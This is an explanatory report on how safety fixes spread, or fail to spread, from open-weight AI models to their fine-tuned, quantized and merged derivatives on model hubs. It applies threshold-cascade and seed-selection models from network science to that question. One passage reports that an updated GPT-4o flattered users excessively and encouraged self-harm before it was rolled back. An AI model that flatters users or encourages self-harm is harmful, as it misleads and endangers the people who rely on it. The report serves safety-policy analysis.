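# Threshold cascades and the uptake of safety fixes across derived open-weight AI models

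## Open-weight models, their derivatives and the problem of fixing them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to what a user types. Developers such as Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team publish them as files. Other people use those files to build and publish new models, which others build on in turn.

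When the original developer finds a safety problem and publishes a correction, every model that others built from the earlier release keeps the earlier weights until someone updates it. A safety fix, meaning any change intended to make a released model or its files safer, therefore spreads through many separate decisions, mostly by people who do not work for the developer. In one theory of such decisions, the threshold model of adoption, each party acts once enough others have acted. Whether this theory fits safety fixes is an open question.

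### How people make one model from another

Few organisations train a large model from scratch, because the computing costs so much. Most start from someone else's published checkpoint (a saved set of weights). *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes the usual ways to build on one.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task or a style of speaking. It can change all the weights, producing a complete new set that replaces the old one, or it can leave them alone and train an adapter, a small extra set of numbers that software loads on top of them (LoRA is the best-known method). Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so the model needs less memory and runs faster, sometimes with a measurable loss of accuracy. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, for instance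 by averaging them, without further training. According to *Model Merging* (2026), people can do this on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and this ease has led to a rapid increase in community-made models.

All of these yield derived models, also called forks. Under the annotation rules in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds on whose models, a model is derived if it was made by training, quantizing or merging another model's weights, but not if it only uses the same architecture or code. This distinction is sensible because reusing weights carries over their flaws, whereas two models that share only a design need not share a flaw in the weights. The model built on is the parent, and the result is the child. A merged model has two or more parents.

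Most of this traffic passes through model hubs, websites where people store, search for and download models. The main one is Hugging Face. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the chipmaker's announcement of the deal, put the collection at more than 3 million models. Each model sits in a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. The repository's front page, the model card, has an optional field for naming the parent. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the hub uses that field to show whether the child is an adapter, a merge, a quantized version or a fine-tune. Filling in the field does not fetch or replace any weights.

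### One model's path to a laptop

In an invented example built from steps that people do take, a developer publishes a general chat model. A small legal-software company downloads it, trains it further on contracts, and uploads the full set of altered weights to its own repository. A repackager, an account that converts other people's models into formats for ordinary computers, downloads the contract model, quantizes it at several levels of precision, and uploads the files to a third repository. A law firm's IT department picks one of those files and puts it in the firm's local registry, an internal store from which staff machines load approved models. A paralegal's laptop then copies the file from the registry and runs it.

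The weights now exist in five places. The first three sets have different numerical values, and the last two are copies of one of the repackager's files. The copy on the laptop runs without the others, so it would keep answering questions about indemnity clauses even if the developer, the legal-software company and the repackager all deleted their repositories.

Hugging Face suggests that uploaders keep quantized versions in separate repositories from the original and link the two through the model card. Real paths are often shorter than the invented one. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) describes trying a new Qwen model on a desktop AI machine. He ran two quantized builds of different sizes from Unsloth, a well-known repackager, so he had two sets of weights for one model, and neither was the full-precision set that Qwen had trained.

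Quantized copies matter because they are the ones people mostly use. The reason, according to *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), is money: running a model at low precision costs far less, and so operators usually put the quantized version into service. (Some developers now publish quantized versions themselves, which takes a step out of the path.)

Two quantized copies of the same parent model may differ. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) put one set of Llama weights through several quantization programs, and no two outputs matched exactly. The paper is about merging adapters, but this mismatch also makes fixes harder to verify. Comparing a quantized file with a reference file can show whether it came from the corrected parent or the faulty one only if the same software, with the same settings, produced both.

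Adapters are a partial exception to this copying. An adapter uploaded on its own contains only a small set of extra numbers, which each user's software combines with a copy of the parent. In principle, a user could load it onto a corrected parent instead. But an adapter is trained on one exact checkpoint, and Cesarano and Monperrus warn that loading it onto a different version produces undefined behaviour. It might work, or it might work badly without any error message.

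### Why a fix to the original leaves the copies alone

Suppose the developer retrains the chat model to repair a safety flaw. Under the convention in Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions*, each repository holds a single checkpoint, and a checkpoint trained on different data belongs in a new repository. If the developer follows this convention, the old weights stay under the old name, and anyone who downloads by that name still gets the flawed model. The old model's card can include a field that points to a newer version, but Hugging Face only uses that field to display a link. The developer could instead overwrite the files in the old repository, but this would repair only future downloads from that repository.

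Further down the path, the legal-software company has to re-base its contract model, which means rebuilding it on the new version of the parent. It must find its training data and settings again, pay for another training run, and check that the result still handles contracts properly. Until it does, the repackager has nothing new to convert. Once the repackager has converted the new model, the IT department has to notice the file, approve it and import it, and the laptop has to copy it again. If any of them does nothing, the fix normally doesn't reach anyone further along.

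*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that an organisation can apply to a fine-tuned model it already has, without waiting for whoever made it. This mostly shifts the decision about fixing the model to the organisation using it. Organisations often reuse models from public hubs without repeating the original safety training, and each must choose whether to deploy, block or patch a given model with incomplete information about how its supplier produced it.

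On personal computers, the final step is often manual. Ollama, a program for running models locally, has a "pull" command that downloads a model and, when run again, updates the local copy. The Linux site It's FOSS notes that Ollama has no separate command for updating installed models, so it advises users to run the pull command periodically. Users can also build a customised model from a pulled one under a new name, which gives them another model to keep track of.

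The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests over the internet, so a change on the servers can reach every user without any of them doing anything. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published, because there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) write that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses its power to update or revoke "with respect to that copy".

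They take this as a reason to keep the most capable models off the hubs. But the provider's control can also cause trouble for a business that has tuned its prompts and filters to one version of a hosted model. If the provider silently replaces that version, Cesarano and Monperrus explain, the business can roll back its own components but not the model. A downloaded copy avoids this problem, so the permanence that gets in the way of fixes is also a reason to download.

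Ordinary software is a closer comparison. A program typically keeps the libraries it uses separate from its own code. A manifest lists each library and its acceptable versions, and a package manager, the tool that installs these dependencies, can replace an old version with a corrected one. Many projects pin exact versions in a lockfile, so somebody has to change the pin, but the change is small, and software can identify which projects need it because the dependency is recorded. Cesarano and Monperrus give an example from the software around AI models. When Nvidia patches a container image (a packaged software environment) that others build on, the patch changes the environment of every training job and service that inherits from it.

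Derived models lack this machinery. Even for an adapter, no package manager checks the link to its exact parent. A full fine-tune is harder still to fix, because training has merged the parent into the child and left no separate component to replace. The nearest software equivalent would be a program whose author pasted in a library's code two years ago and has been editing it ever since.

### Three meanings of uptake

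"Adoption" of a fix can mean three things. Uptake among derived models is the share of derived-model repositories whose maintainers have added the fix to the files. Uptake among downloads is the share of new downloads in a given period that include the fix. Uptake among running copies is the share of copies in use that have the fix, and it is the relevant measure for most questions about harm.

These measures can differ widely. Suppose the legal-software company has re-based and the repackager in the invented case replaces its files the same day. Only two repositories have changed out of what may be hundreds of forks of the chat model, so uptake among derived models hardly moves. If the repackager is popular, uptake among downloads may jump overnight, but the paralegal's laptop still runs the old file. If fifty hobbyists instead re-base fifty forks that nobody downloads, uptake among derived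 models looks high without anyone being safer.

Repositories, downloads and running copies also differ in how well an outsider can observe them. Repositories on a public hub have a visible history, but a changed file shows only that something changed, and confirming the fix means testing the weights. Downloads are easy to count but hard to interpret. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of the use of open language models, counts any request to the address that hosts a model's files as a download. Bots and automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same model therefore inflate the totals, while a company that downloads a model once and copies it across its own machines counts once, however large the deployment. For running copies, Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking real-world spread and use among the basic obstacles to managing the risks of open-weight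 models.

Lambert and Brand find that the other usage data they could get correlate strongly with downloads. This supports using downloads to judge which model families are popular. Downloads are less helpful for tracking whether people who downloaded a model in March came back for the corrected one in June.

Their count of derived models needs similar care. It relies on the parent field in the model card and excludes files repackaged for local use, so that re-uploads do not inflate the number of fine-tunes. This is reasonable for their purpose, but the excluded files matter for safety fixes because they are the ones that end up on laptops.

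### Cascades and starting points

A fix does not pass automatically from a parent model to its derivatives. Its spread depends on the decisions of maintainers, repackagers and users, who can see some of what the others do. A fine-tuner might reasonably wait to re-base her model until her tools support the new version and a few respected forks have moved to it without trouble. Her threshold is the number or share of others who must adopt the fix before she does. If thresholds are low enough in the right places, the first adopters meet the thresholds of a second group, whose adoption meets those of a third, and the fix spreads in a cascade.

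Safety fixes may not spread this way. A repackager whose scripts convert every new release within hours responds only to the parent model. A hobbyist who lost interest in a fork last year will not update it, however many others adopt the fix.

A developer, a hub or a regulator could get a few nodes in the network to adopt a fix first, by persuasion, payment or rule. A node is an account or repository that others build on or copy from, and the nodes chosen to go first are called seeds. Unsloth, whose files Willison was running, is one candidate, since Hugging Face's own report on open models, as quoted by Constellation Research, places it among the largest sources of derived models. Corrected files from Unsloth would put a fix into a great many downloads. No published study appears to have tested whether seeding a model safety fix in this way would also prompt others to act, and so speed uptake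 everywhere. The evidence has to come from other settings in which researchers have tried targeting, and from the spread of edits that strip safety training out of models, which travel through the same hubs.

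## How a threshold cascade works

The simplest threshold model has no network. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Granovetter imagined 100 people in a town square, any of whom might join a riot. Each person joins once the number already rioting reaches their threshold, which Granovetter treated as the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the costs. The main cost is the risk of arrest, which falls as the riot grows, and people differ in how much of that risk they will accept.

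Suppose 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. That leads the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them lead the person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the same window would break, but nobody else would join after seeing a single rioter, and the riot would end with one participant. This change raises the crowd's average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would blame the full riot on a crowd of radicals and the broken window on one madman among solid citizens, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both cases.

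*Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) gives a smaller example with two groups of ten people, both with an average threshold of 4.5. In the first group, the thresholds run from 0 to 9, and everyone ends up adopting. In the second, five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9. Only the first five adopt, because each of the others needs to see nine adopters.

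So the average threshold is a poor guide to the outcome. The outcome depends on how thresholds are distributed, and in particular on whether, at every level the count reaches, someone's threshold is low enough for them to join next. In Granovetter's model, if r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. If 60 per cent have joined, the next round's rioters are everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less. Growth stops at the first level where F(r) = r.

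The 0-to-99 crowd is artificial, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When nearly everyone's threshold is close to 25, hardly anyone starts rioting. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. At that width, about two people in a hundred will riot unprompted, and just enough people have thresholds of three, four and five for the riot to keep growing until it draws in most of the crowd.

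Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Granovetter calculated that if a city's population has thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, and crowds of 100 form at random, about half of those crowds would produce either no rioters or one. They would contain nobody with a threshold of zero, or one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1 per cent.

When a safety fix stalls after a few adopters, an observer can infer little about what everyone else thinks of it. A thousand maintainers might each be willing to update as soon as one other has. If nobody goes first, nobody updates, and an observer sees the same result as if all thousand had rejected the fix.

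### When people see only their neighbours

Everyone in Granovetter's square can see everyone else. He relaxed this a little by letting friends count double. A person with a threshold of 50 per cent would normally stay out of a riot that 48 of 100 people had joined. But if she knows 20 people in the crowd and 15 of them are rioting, her weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and she joins. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the 0-to-99 crowd, the full riot usually did not happen, and the most common result was a single rioter.

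In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) modelled people who see only their neighbours, meaning the people they are directly tied to. Each person is a node, and the number of neighbours is the node's degree, k. A node adopts once a share φ of its neighbours has adopted, and it never reverts.

Suppose a cascade starts from one adopter in a very large network where each node has only a few ties, placed at random. In the early rounds, hardly any node has more than one neighbour who has adopted, because the network has few short loops. The cascade can then grow only through nodes that need just one adopting neighbour, which Watts called vulnerable. One neighbour out of k is a share of 1/k, so a node is vulnerable if its degree is at most 1/φ. With φ = 0.18, a node with five neighbours is vulnerable because one in five is 20 per cent, but a node with six is not because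 one in six is under 17 per cent.

A global cascade, one that takes in a sizeable part of the whole network, needs vulnerable nodes that link up with one another. Watts's condition for this is

Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ > z

where pₖ is the share of nodes that have k neighbours, ρₖ is the probability that such a node is vulnerable, z is the average number of neighbours, and the sum runs over all values of k.

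*Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, 2026) divides both sides of the formula by z, which makes it easier to follow. A tie chosen at random leads to a node with k neighbours with probability kpₖ/z, because a node with ten ties sits at the end of ten times as many ties as a node with one. That node adopts with probability ρₖ, and if it does, it has k − 1 other ties along which to pass the adoption on. Multiplying these three quantities and summing over every k gives the average number of onward ties that each tie opens up. As with the reproduction number of an epidemic, the cascade can grow if this average is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

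Here is the arithmetic for φ = 0.18, first with an average of four neighbours and then with eight. It counts only nodes with two to five neighbours, because nodes with more are not vulnerable and nodes with one have no other neighbour to influence.

| Neighbours (k) | k(k − 1) | Share of nodes, average 4 | Contribution | Share of nodes, average 8 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 14.7% | 0.29 | 1.1% | 0.02 |
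| 3 | 6 | 19.5% | 1.17 | 2.9% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 12 | 19.5% | 2.34 | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 20 | 15.6% | 3.13 | 9.2% | 1.83 |
| Sum | | | 6.9 | | 2.7 |

With an average of four ties, the sum of 6.9 exceeds 4, so a single adopter has some chance of setting off a global cascade. Doubling the average to eight lowers the sum to 2.7, far short of 8, which makes a global cascade from a small start impossible.

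Repeating the calculation for other averages shows that the condition holds when nodes have between just over one and about 5.8 neighbours on average. Below that range, the network splits into small, disconnected pieces, and adoption cannot spread beyond the piece where it started. Above it, most nodes have so many neighbours that a single adopter among them is too small a share to make the node adopt. Watts's simulations of networks with 10,000 nodes gave nearly the same range.

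Near the top of the range, cascades are rare but reach almost the whole network when they happen. The connected group of vulnerable nodes is small, so most starting points miss it. If one hits it, the whole group adopts, and other nodes, for which one adopting neighbor would not have been enough, now have several. Watts stressed how deceptive this is, since a network can withstand hundreds of small shocks and then change almost completely after one that looked just like the others. If fixes spread this way, a series of fixes that failed to spread would be weak evidence about the next one.

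The condition applies only to very small starting groups, and Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal note that it gives neither the probability that a particular seed succeeds nor the final size of the cascade. It would not cover a developer who persuaded a twentieth of all fork maintainers to update on the same day, because many of the remaining maintainers would see two or three adopters from the start.

### Where thresholds come from, and how clusters resist

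Watts took φ as given. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, derived a threshold from a coordination game, in which people do better by matching each other. In an invented example, two maintainers who exchange files gain 2 each if both use an old file format, 3 each if both use a safer new one, and nothing if their formats differ. Each maintainer has to use the same format with all her contacts. If two of her five contacts have switched, she would get 2 × 3 = 6 from the new format and 3 × 2 = 6 from the old, so her threshold is two in five.

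If matching on the old option is worth a, matching on the new one is worth b, and a mismatch is worth nothing, the threshold q equals a/(a + b), so a better new option lowers it. If a corrected model is worth the same to its user whatever other people run, users have nothing to coordinate and this kind of threshold would not exist. The number of other adopters should then matter only as information about whether the fix works.

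Morris then asked how high q can be for a behaviour to spread from some finite group to an infinite population. The limit is one half for people in a line who each watch the person on either side, and one quarter for people on a square grid who each watch four others. He proved that the limit never exceeds one half on any network of the kind he studied, so a behaviour that people adopt only when most of their neighbours have cannot spread from a small group by this route.

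One of Morris's examples is a hierarchy, which has the same shape as a family of models. Everyone has one superior and m subordinates, and the highest threshold at which a change can still spread is 1/(m + 1). If each model had nine children, a fix would spread only if maintainers were willing to adopt it when just one of their ten neighbours had. But Morris assumed that any two neighbours influence each other equally, and the maintainer of a fork probably watches the parent model much more closely than the parent's developer watches the fork.

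A group never adopts a behaviour if none of its members has adopted it at the start and each has more than 1 − q of their contacts inside the group, because outsiders then make up less than a share q of anyone's contacts. With q = 0.4, a circle of maintainers who each have four of their five contacts inside the circle would keep the old format even if everyone else switched, since only one in five of their contacts would have changed. Morris proved that in his model only such cohesive groups can stop a behaviour from spreading, given a suitable finite group to start it. Seeding a fix outside such a group cannot convert anyone inside it, which matters when choosing seeds.

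Morris gave everybody the same threshold. Munif, Couthures and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds*, worked out a similar condition for people whose thresholds differ, in a model where each person also has a private opinion that changes gradually. A group holds its position if each member gives enough weight to the others, and how much is enough depends on that member's own thresholds. In one simulation on a grid, unequal thresholds produced groups that would hold out whatever outsiders did. When every agent had the average thresholds instead, the simulation ended with no such groups. An analyst who replaced maintainers' varied thresholds with one typical figure could therefore miss the groups that would hold out.

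### Simple and complex contagion

Tightly knit groups can also help a behaviour spread once it is inside them. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions, where one exposure is enough, as with a cold or a piece of news, from complex contagions, where people want confirmation from several sources before they act. Its examples of complex contagions include risky social movements and unproven technologies.

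A long tie links people in distant parts of a network who have few contacts in common. Long ties spread news well because each one carries it into a new region. But Centola and Macy found that, as thresholds rise, long ties can slow the spread of behaviour that needs reinforcement.

For example, suppose people are numbered around a large ring and each watches the two nearest people on either side, so that person 3 watches 1, 2, 4 and 5. Everyone adopts a behaviour after seeing two adopters. If 1 and 2 adopt, then 3 sees both of them and adopts, 4 sees 2 and 3 and adopts, and the behaviour continues to spread around the ring. If the tie between 2 and 4 is replaced with one between 2 and 40, persons 4 and 5 each see only one adopter, person 3, and the spread stops in that direction. Person 40 also sees only one adopter and does not adopt. If one exposure were enough, the same change would speed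 up the spread by letting it also start from person 40.

Centola and Macy concluded that complex contagion depends mainly on the width of the bridges between parts of a network, meaning how many overlapping ties connect them. According to *Complex contagions* (2022), a later survey chapter, close relationships tend to form wide bridges because they cluster together, which may explain why so many innovations have spread from one place to the next. Wide bridges can also cross long distances online.

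Centola (2010) tested this on real people in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*. According to the Network Dynamics Group's own summary, *Spreading Behavior Online*, the experiment recruited more than 1,500 people to a health website and randomly placed them in anonymous networks. Some networks had tight clusters of overlapping ties, and the others had random ties. According to The Journalist's Resource, participants could learn of a health forum only through messages from their network contacts.

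In the clustered networks, 54 per cent of people registered for the forum, compared with 38 per cent in the random ones, and the behaviour spread four times faster, according to the medical news service HealthDay. Participants with one friend in the forum returned to it 15 per cent of the time, compared with over 30 per cent for those with two friends and over 40 per cent for those with three.

The comparison between networks is strong evidence because people were assigned to them at random. But registering for a free forum takes almost no effort, while re-basing a model can take days of work. It is unclear whether reinforcement would be needed more in that case or would matter little compared with who has the time. The return rates also do not appear to follow the strict rule in the ring example. They rise in steps from well above zero, so one friend was sometimes enough.

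*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a minority could change a convention that a group had already settled on. The researchers formed ten online groups of roughly 20 to 30 people, in which partners earned money when both gave the same name to a pictured face. After a group had agreed on a name, members planted by the researchers began to insist on a different one. When the planted members made up about a quarter of the group, most of the others switched to the new name. Smaller minorities failed. The researchers expected the critical share to vary between settings, so a quarter should not be taken as a target for safety fixes. The experiment also relied on planted members who never gave way.

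### Noise, long ties and popular nodes

Under a strict threshold rule, a person who stays one adopter short of their threshold never joins. Real people are less consistent. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaces Granovetter's rule with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the number of adopters approaches the threshold. On average, the simulated people acted against the strict rule about 3 per cent of the time.

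They returned to groups of 100 with bell-curve thresholds around 25 and the critical standard deviation of 12.2. Under the strict rule, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the others failed. With noise, almost every group reached full participation within 25 rounds. A gap in the thresholds stops a cascade permanently under the strict rule, but with noise it stops the cascade only until somebody happens to join early. This happens more often in bigger groups, so groups of 1,000 reached full participation in about ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable. Noise could also supply a missing instigator and start cascades that would never have begun under the strict rule.

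Noise also weakens the case against long ties. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) advises anyone who wants to spread a behaviour to create long ties rather than ties between people who already share a contact. In the ring example, person 40 sees one adopter and needs two. If people in that position occasionally adopt anyway, each long tie has some chance of starting the behaviour in a new region, where overlapping local ties can then spread it. The disagreement with Centola and Macy is therefore largely about how often a single exposure works, and Centola's 15 per cent suggests that it sometimes does, at least for an easy behaviour.

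*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulates 1,000 firms deciding whether to adopt a digital technology. When firms copied whatever enough of their neighbours were doing, the median final adoption level was only 1.2 per cent. Cascades occurred when firms considered only neighbours that were outperforming them. These cascades took off once about two-fifths of the local ties had been replaced with random ones, which looks like further support for long ties.

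However, each firm in those networks had only about four neighbours, and perhaps one of them was doing better than it was. One successful neighbour could therefore be enough to persuade a firm to adopt, so this was hardly a test of complex contagion. In denser networks, cascades still occurred when firms had to see at least two successful adopters, provided that the starting group was large enough and clustered. The study also reproduces Granovetter's result on a network. With the average threshold held fixed, a minority of very receptive firms could set off cascades that did not occur when all firms had the same threshold.

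Very receptive nodes also affect Watts's result about having too many ties. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal found that the outcome in highly connected networks depends on how many thresholds lie close to zero. Extra ties hinder a cascade only when these very low thresholds are scarce. Suppose the share of nodes with thresholds below some small value x is proportional to the square root of x. Doubling everyone's ties then cuts a typical node's chance of responding to one neighbour by a factor of about 1.4, but the node can pass the behaviour on to twice as many neighbours, so the cascade spreads more easily. If the share is instead proportional to x squared, the chance of responding falls by a factor of four, which outweighs the doubled number of neighbours.

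Their model, like Watts's, assigns each node a threshold independently of how many neighbours it has. They name this as a limitation and cite earlier studies of what happens when the two are correlated. The cascade condition shows how much that correlation can matter.

In an invented network, nine nodes in ten have 3 neighbours and the rest have 20, for an average of 4.7. One node in ten will adopt after a single neighbour does, and the others adopt only once 40 per cent of their neighbours have. With the same network and the same list of thresholds, the sum in the condition depends on which nodes are the responsive ones. If they are scattered at random, the sum is 4.3, just short of 4.7, and small seeds fail. The sum is 38 if they are exactly the nodes with 20 neighbours, and 0.6 if they are all among the nodes with 3.

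A popular repackager with automated conversion would be a responsive node with many ties, while a popular fork whose maintainer tests every change for weeks would also have many ties but be slow to respond.

### What the models assume

Anyone who applies these models to safety fixes assumes some or all of the following: thresholds are equal, ties stay fixed, nobody reverses an adoption, and everybody can see who has adopted.

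The assumption of equal thresholds is the easiest to drop. Granovetter built his model around unequal thresholds, and Watts's model allows them, although his main example gives every node the same φ. Some assumption about which nodes have which thresholds is harder to avoid, because changing only that moved the sum in the invented network from 0.6 to 38.

With fixed ties, the researcher draws the network once and then runs the cascade on it. But people keep publishing new forks while a fix is spreading, and some build on the flawed weights because they already have them. Each such fork adds a node that has not adopted the fix and may change what the maintainers of neighbouring models see.

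In Granovetter's and Watts's models, adoption is permanent. Macy and Evtushenko had to drop this assumption because, with noise and no reversal, everyone eventually adopts, however unattractive the behaviour is. If adopters can reverse, a network may never settle. Munif and colleagues describe two agents who keep copying each other's last action and so swap actions forever. A maintainer who finds that a corrected parent model has broken her fork can restore the old files within minutes.

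In a threshold cascade, people act once they see that enough others have. This is easy to see in a riot, but the uptake of a safety fix is much less visible. If a maintainer adopts a fix by re-basing her fork but doesn't mention it on the model card, other maintainers have no easy way to count her towards their own thresholds.

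## How the models choose which nodes to start with

A developer with a safety fix to spread can rarely approach every fork maintainer, but might persuade a few to adopt it on the first day. If there are 200 forks and the developer has enough staff time to work with five maintainers, there are about 2.5 billion ways to choose the five. The five with the most followers may be a poor choice if they all have the same followers.

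Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) defined this problem precisely in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*. It came from marketing, where a company hands out free samples and hopes that the recipients' friends will buy the product. Given a network and a number k, the task is to find the k seeds that produce the most adopters, on average, by the time the spread stops. Finding the exact best set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently on every large network.

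### The linear threshold model

In their linear threshold model, each node v gives each neighbour w a weight b(v,w), which represents how much v cares about what w does. The weights that a node gives to its neighbours add up to 1 at most. Each node also has a threshold θ(v), drawn at random so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The node adopts, permanently, once

Σ b(v,w) ≥ θ(v)

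where the sum runs over the neighbours that have already adopted.

Suppose a maintainer gives a weight of 0.5 to the parent model's developer, 0.3 to a popular fork and 0.2 to a friend's fork. If the developer and the friend have adopted a fix, their weights add up to 0.7, and there is a 70 per cent chance that her threshold is 0.7 or lower. Weights need not be mutual, so she can give the developer a high weight while the developer gives her none. A maintainer's weights can also add up to less than 1. If the owner of a neglected fork has weights that total only 0.1, there is a 90 per cent chance that he never adopts the fix, whatever everyone else does.

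The random thresholds represent the planner's uncertainty about each maintainer's actual threshold. The planner can still look for the seeds that do best on average over all possible thresholds.

### Picking seeds one at a time

Averaged in this way, the number of adopters has diminishing returns, or in mathematical terms is submodular. A seed adds at least as much to a small set of seeds as it would to a larger set that contains the small one. If f(S) is the expected number of adopters from a seed set S, and T contains S, then for any further node v

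f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T)

To prove this, Kempe and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a random choice. Before anything spreads, each node picks at most one neighbour to follow, with a probability equal to that neighbour's weight, and later adopts if that neighbour does. They showed that this gives every outcome the same probability as the threshold rule. Once the nodes have picked, each possible seed has a fixed set of direct and indirect followers. A new seed adds only the nodes in its set that the earlier seeds missed, and fewer of these remain as the number of earlier seeds grows.

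Diminishing returns make it safe to choose seeds greedily. The algorithm first tries each node as the only seed, simulating the spread many times (Kempe and colleagues used 10,000 runs) and averaging the results. It keeps the node with the highest average spread. It then tries each remaining node alongside those already chosen, keeps whichever adds most, and repeats this step until it has k seeds. To choose five seeds among 200 forks, it evaluates 990 sets instead of all 2.5 billion possible ones.

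In a hypothetical example, repackager A would bring in 40 forks and repackager B 35, but 30 of B's forks would follow A anyway. A smaller account, C, would bring in 12 forks that follow neither A nor B. Choosing the two accounts with the largest individual reach selects A and B, which together bring in 45 forks. The greedy algorithm picks A first and then C, because C adds 12 forks and B would add only 5, for a total of 52 forks.

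The greedy algorithm's result is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible, less a small allowance for error in the simulations. If the best ten seeds would produce 1,000 adopters on average, the ten that the algorithm picks will produce at least about 630. This minimum holds even for the worst possible network, but it doesn't measure what share of the network adopts.

The 63 per cent figure follows from diminishing returns. At any step, adding all k of the best seeds would close the gap between the current result and the best possible one. At least one of those seeds would therefore close 1/k of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. With ten seeds, each step leaves at most nine-tenths of the gap, so ten steps leave at most 35 per cent. As k grows, this limit approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, which leaves the greedy method with at least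 63 per cent of the best result.

Kempe and colleagues tried the algorithm on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. Under the linear threshold model, greedy seeds produced about 18 per cent more adopters than seeding the physicists with the most ties. Many of the best-connected physicists were tied to one another, so seeding all of them was wasteful. Kempe and colleagues based the weights on counts of joint papers, and nobody has measured the equivalent for fork maintainers.

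The guarantee also holds when nodes have different weights. A planner could weight each derived model by its downloads, and the algorithm would then target the total downloads of the models that adopt the fix instead of the number of models that adopt it.

### When two seeds succeed and one fails

If thresholds are fixed and the planner knows them, diminishing returns can fail. For example, in a network of five nodes, A to E, suppose A and B watch nobody. C, D and E each watch A and B, and adopt only when both have.

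| Seeds | Final adopters |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 5 |
| C | 1 |
| C and D | 2 |

B adds one adopter as the first seed but four when A is already a seed, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. The greedy algorithm can therefore choose badly, because all five nodes look equally good as a first seed. If it picks C, any second seed adds just one more adopter. With 1,000 followers instead of three, the best pair would convert 1,002 nodes and the greedy pair would probably convert two.

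The linear threshold model removes the jump in this network by averaging over possible thresholds. If C, D and E each give a weight of one half to A and one half to B, then seeding A alone gives each of them an even chance of adopting, for an expected total of 2.5 adopters, counting A. Adding B raises the total by another 2.5, to 5.

The guarantee depends on the kind of thresholds the nodes have. Kempe and colleagues proved that with fixed thresholds, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to come within any useful factor of the best result on every network, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. They also conjectured, and mathematicians later proved, that the guarantee holds with random thresholds if each node's chance of adopting has diminishing returns, so that a neighbour that adopts second never raises that chance by more than it would have by adopting first.

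Complex contagion in its strict form, where one adopter has no effect and two are enough, violates this condition. Real behaviour may not violate it by much. In Centola's health-forum experiment, the second friend mattered about as much as the first. A maintainer who re-bases her fork only after seeing two respected forks do so safely would violate it more clearly.

### The smallest set that converts everyone

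A regulator might instead want the fewest seeds that would eventually convert the whole network. This is also very hard when thresholds are fixed. Chen proved in 2009 that, under a standard assumption about the limits of computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a seed set within a polylogarithmic factor of the smallest. A polylogarithmic factor is a power of the logarithm of the network's size. For a million nodes, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 400, so an algorithm with that guarantee could return 4,000 seeds when ten would be enough. Chen's result rules out even a guarantee this loose for networks in general.

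Choosing the starting nodes remains hard even if the goal is to reach only a fixed fraction of the network, or if every node waits for a majority of its neighbours. But these hardness results concern the worst networks, and efficient methods exist for some simple shapes, including trees. Families of derived models resemble trees where there has been little merging.

Goldberg and Liu (2018), in *The Diffusion of Networking Technologies*, found a more tractable version of the problem. They studied internet upgrades such as secure routing, which benefit two networks only if every network on some path between them has also upgraded. In their model, each node has a threshold and adopts when doing so would make it part of a connected group of at least that many adopters. A node with a threshold of 50 would join a connected group of 49 adopters even if only one of them was its neighbour, but it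 would not adopt if the 49 were scattered around the internet.

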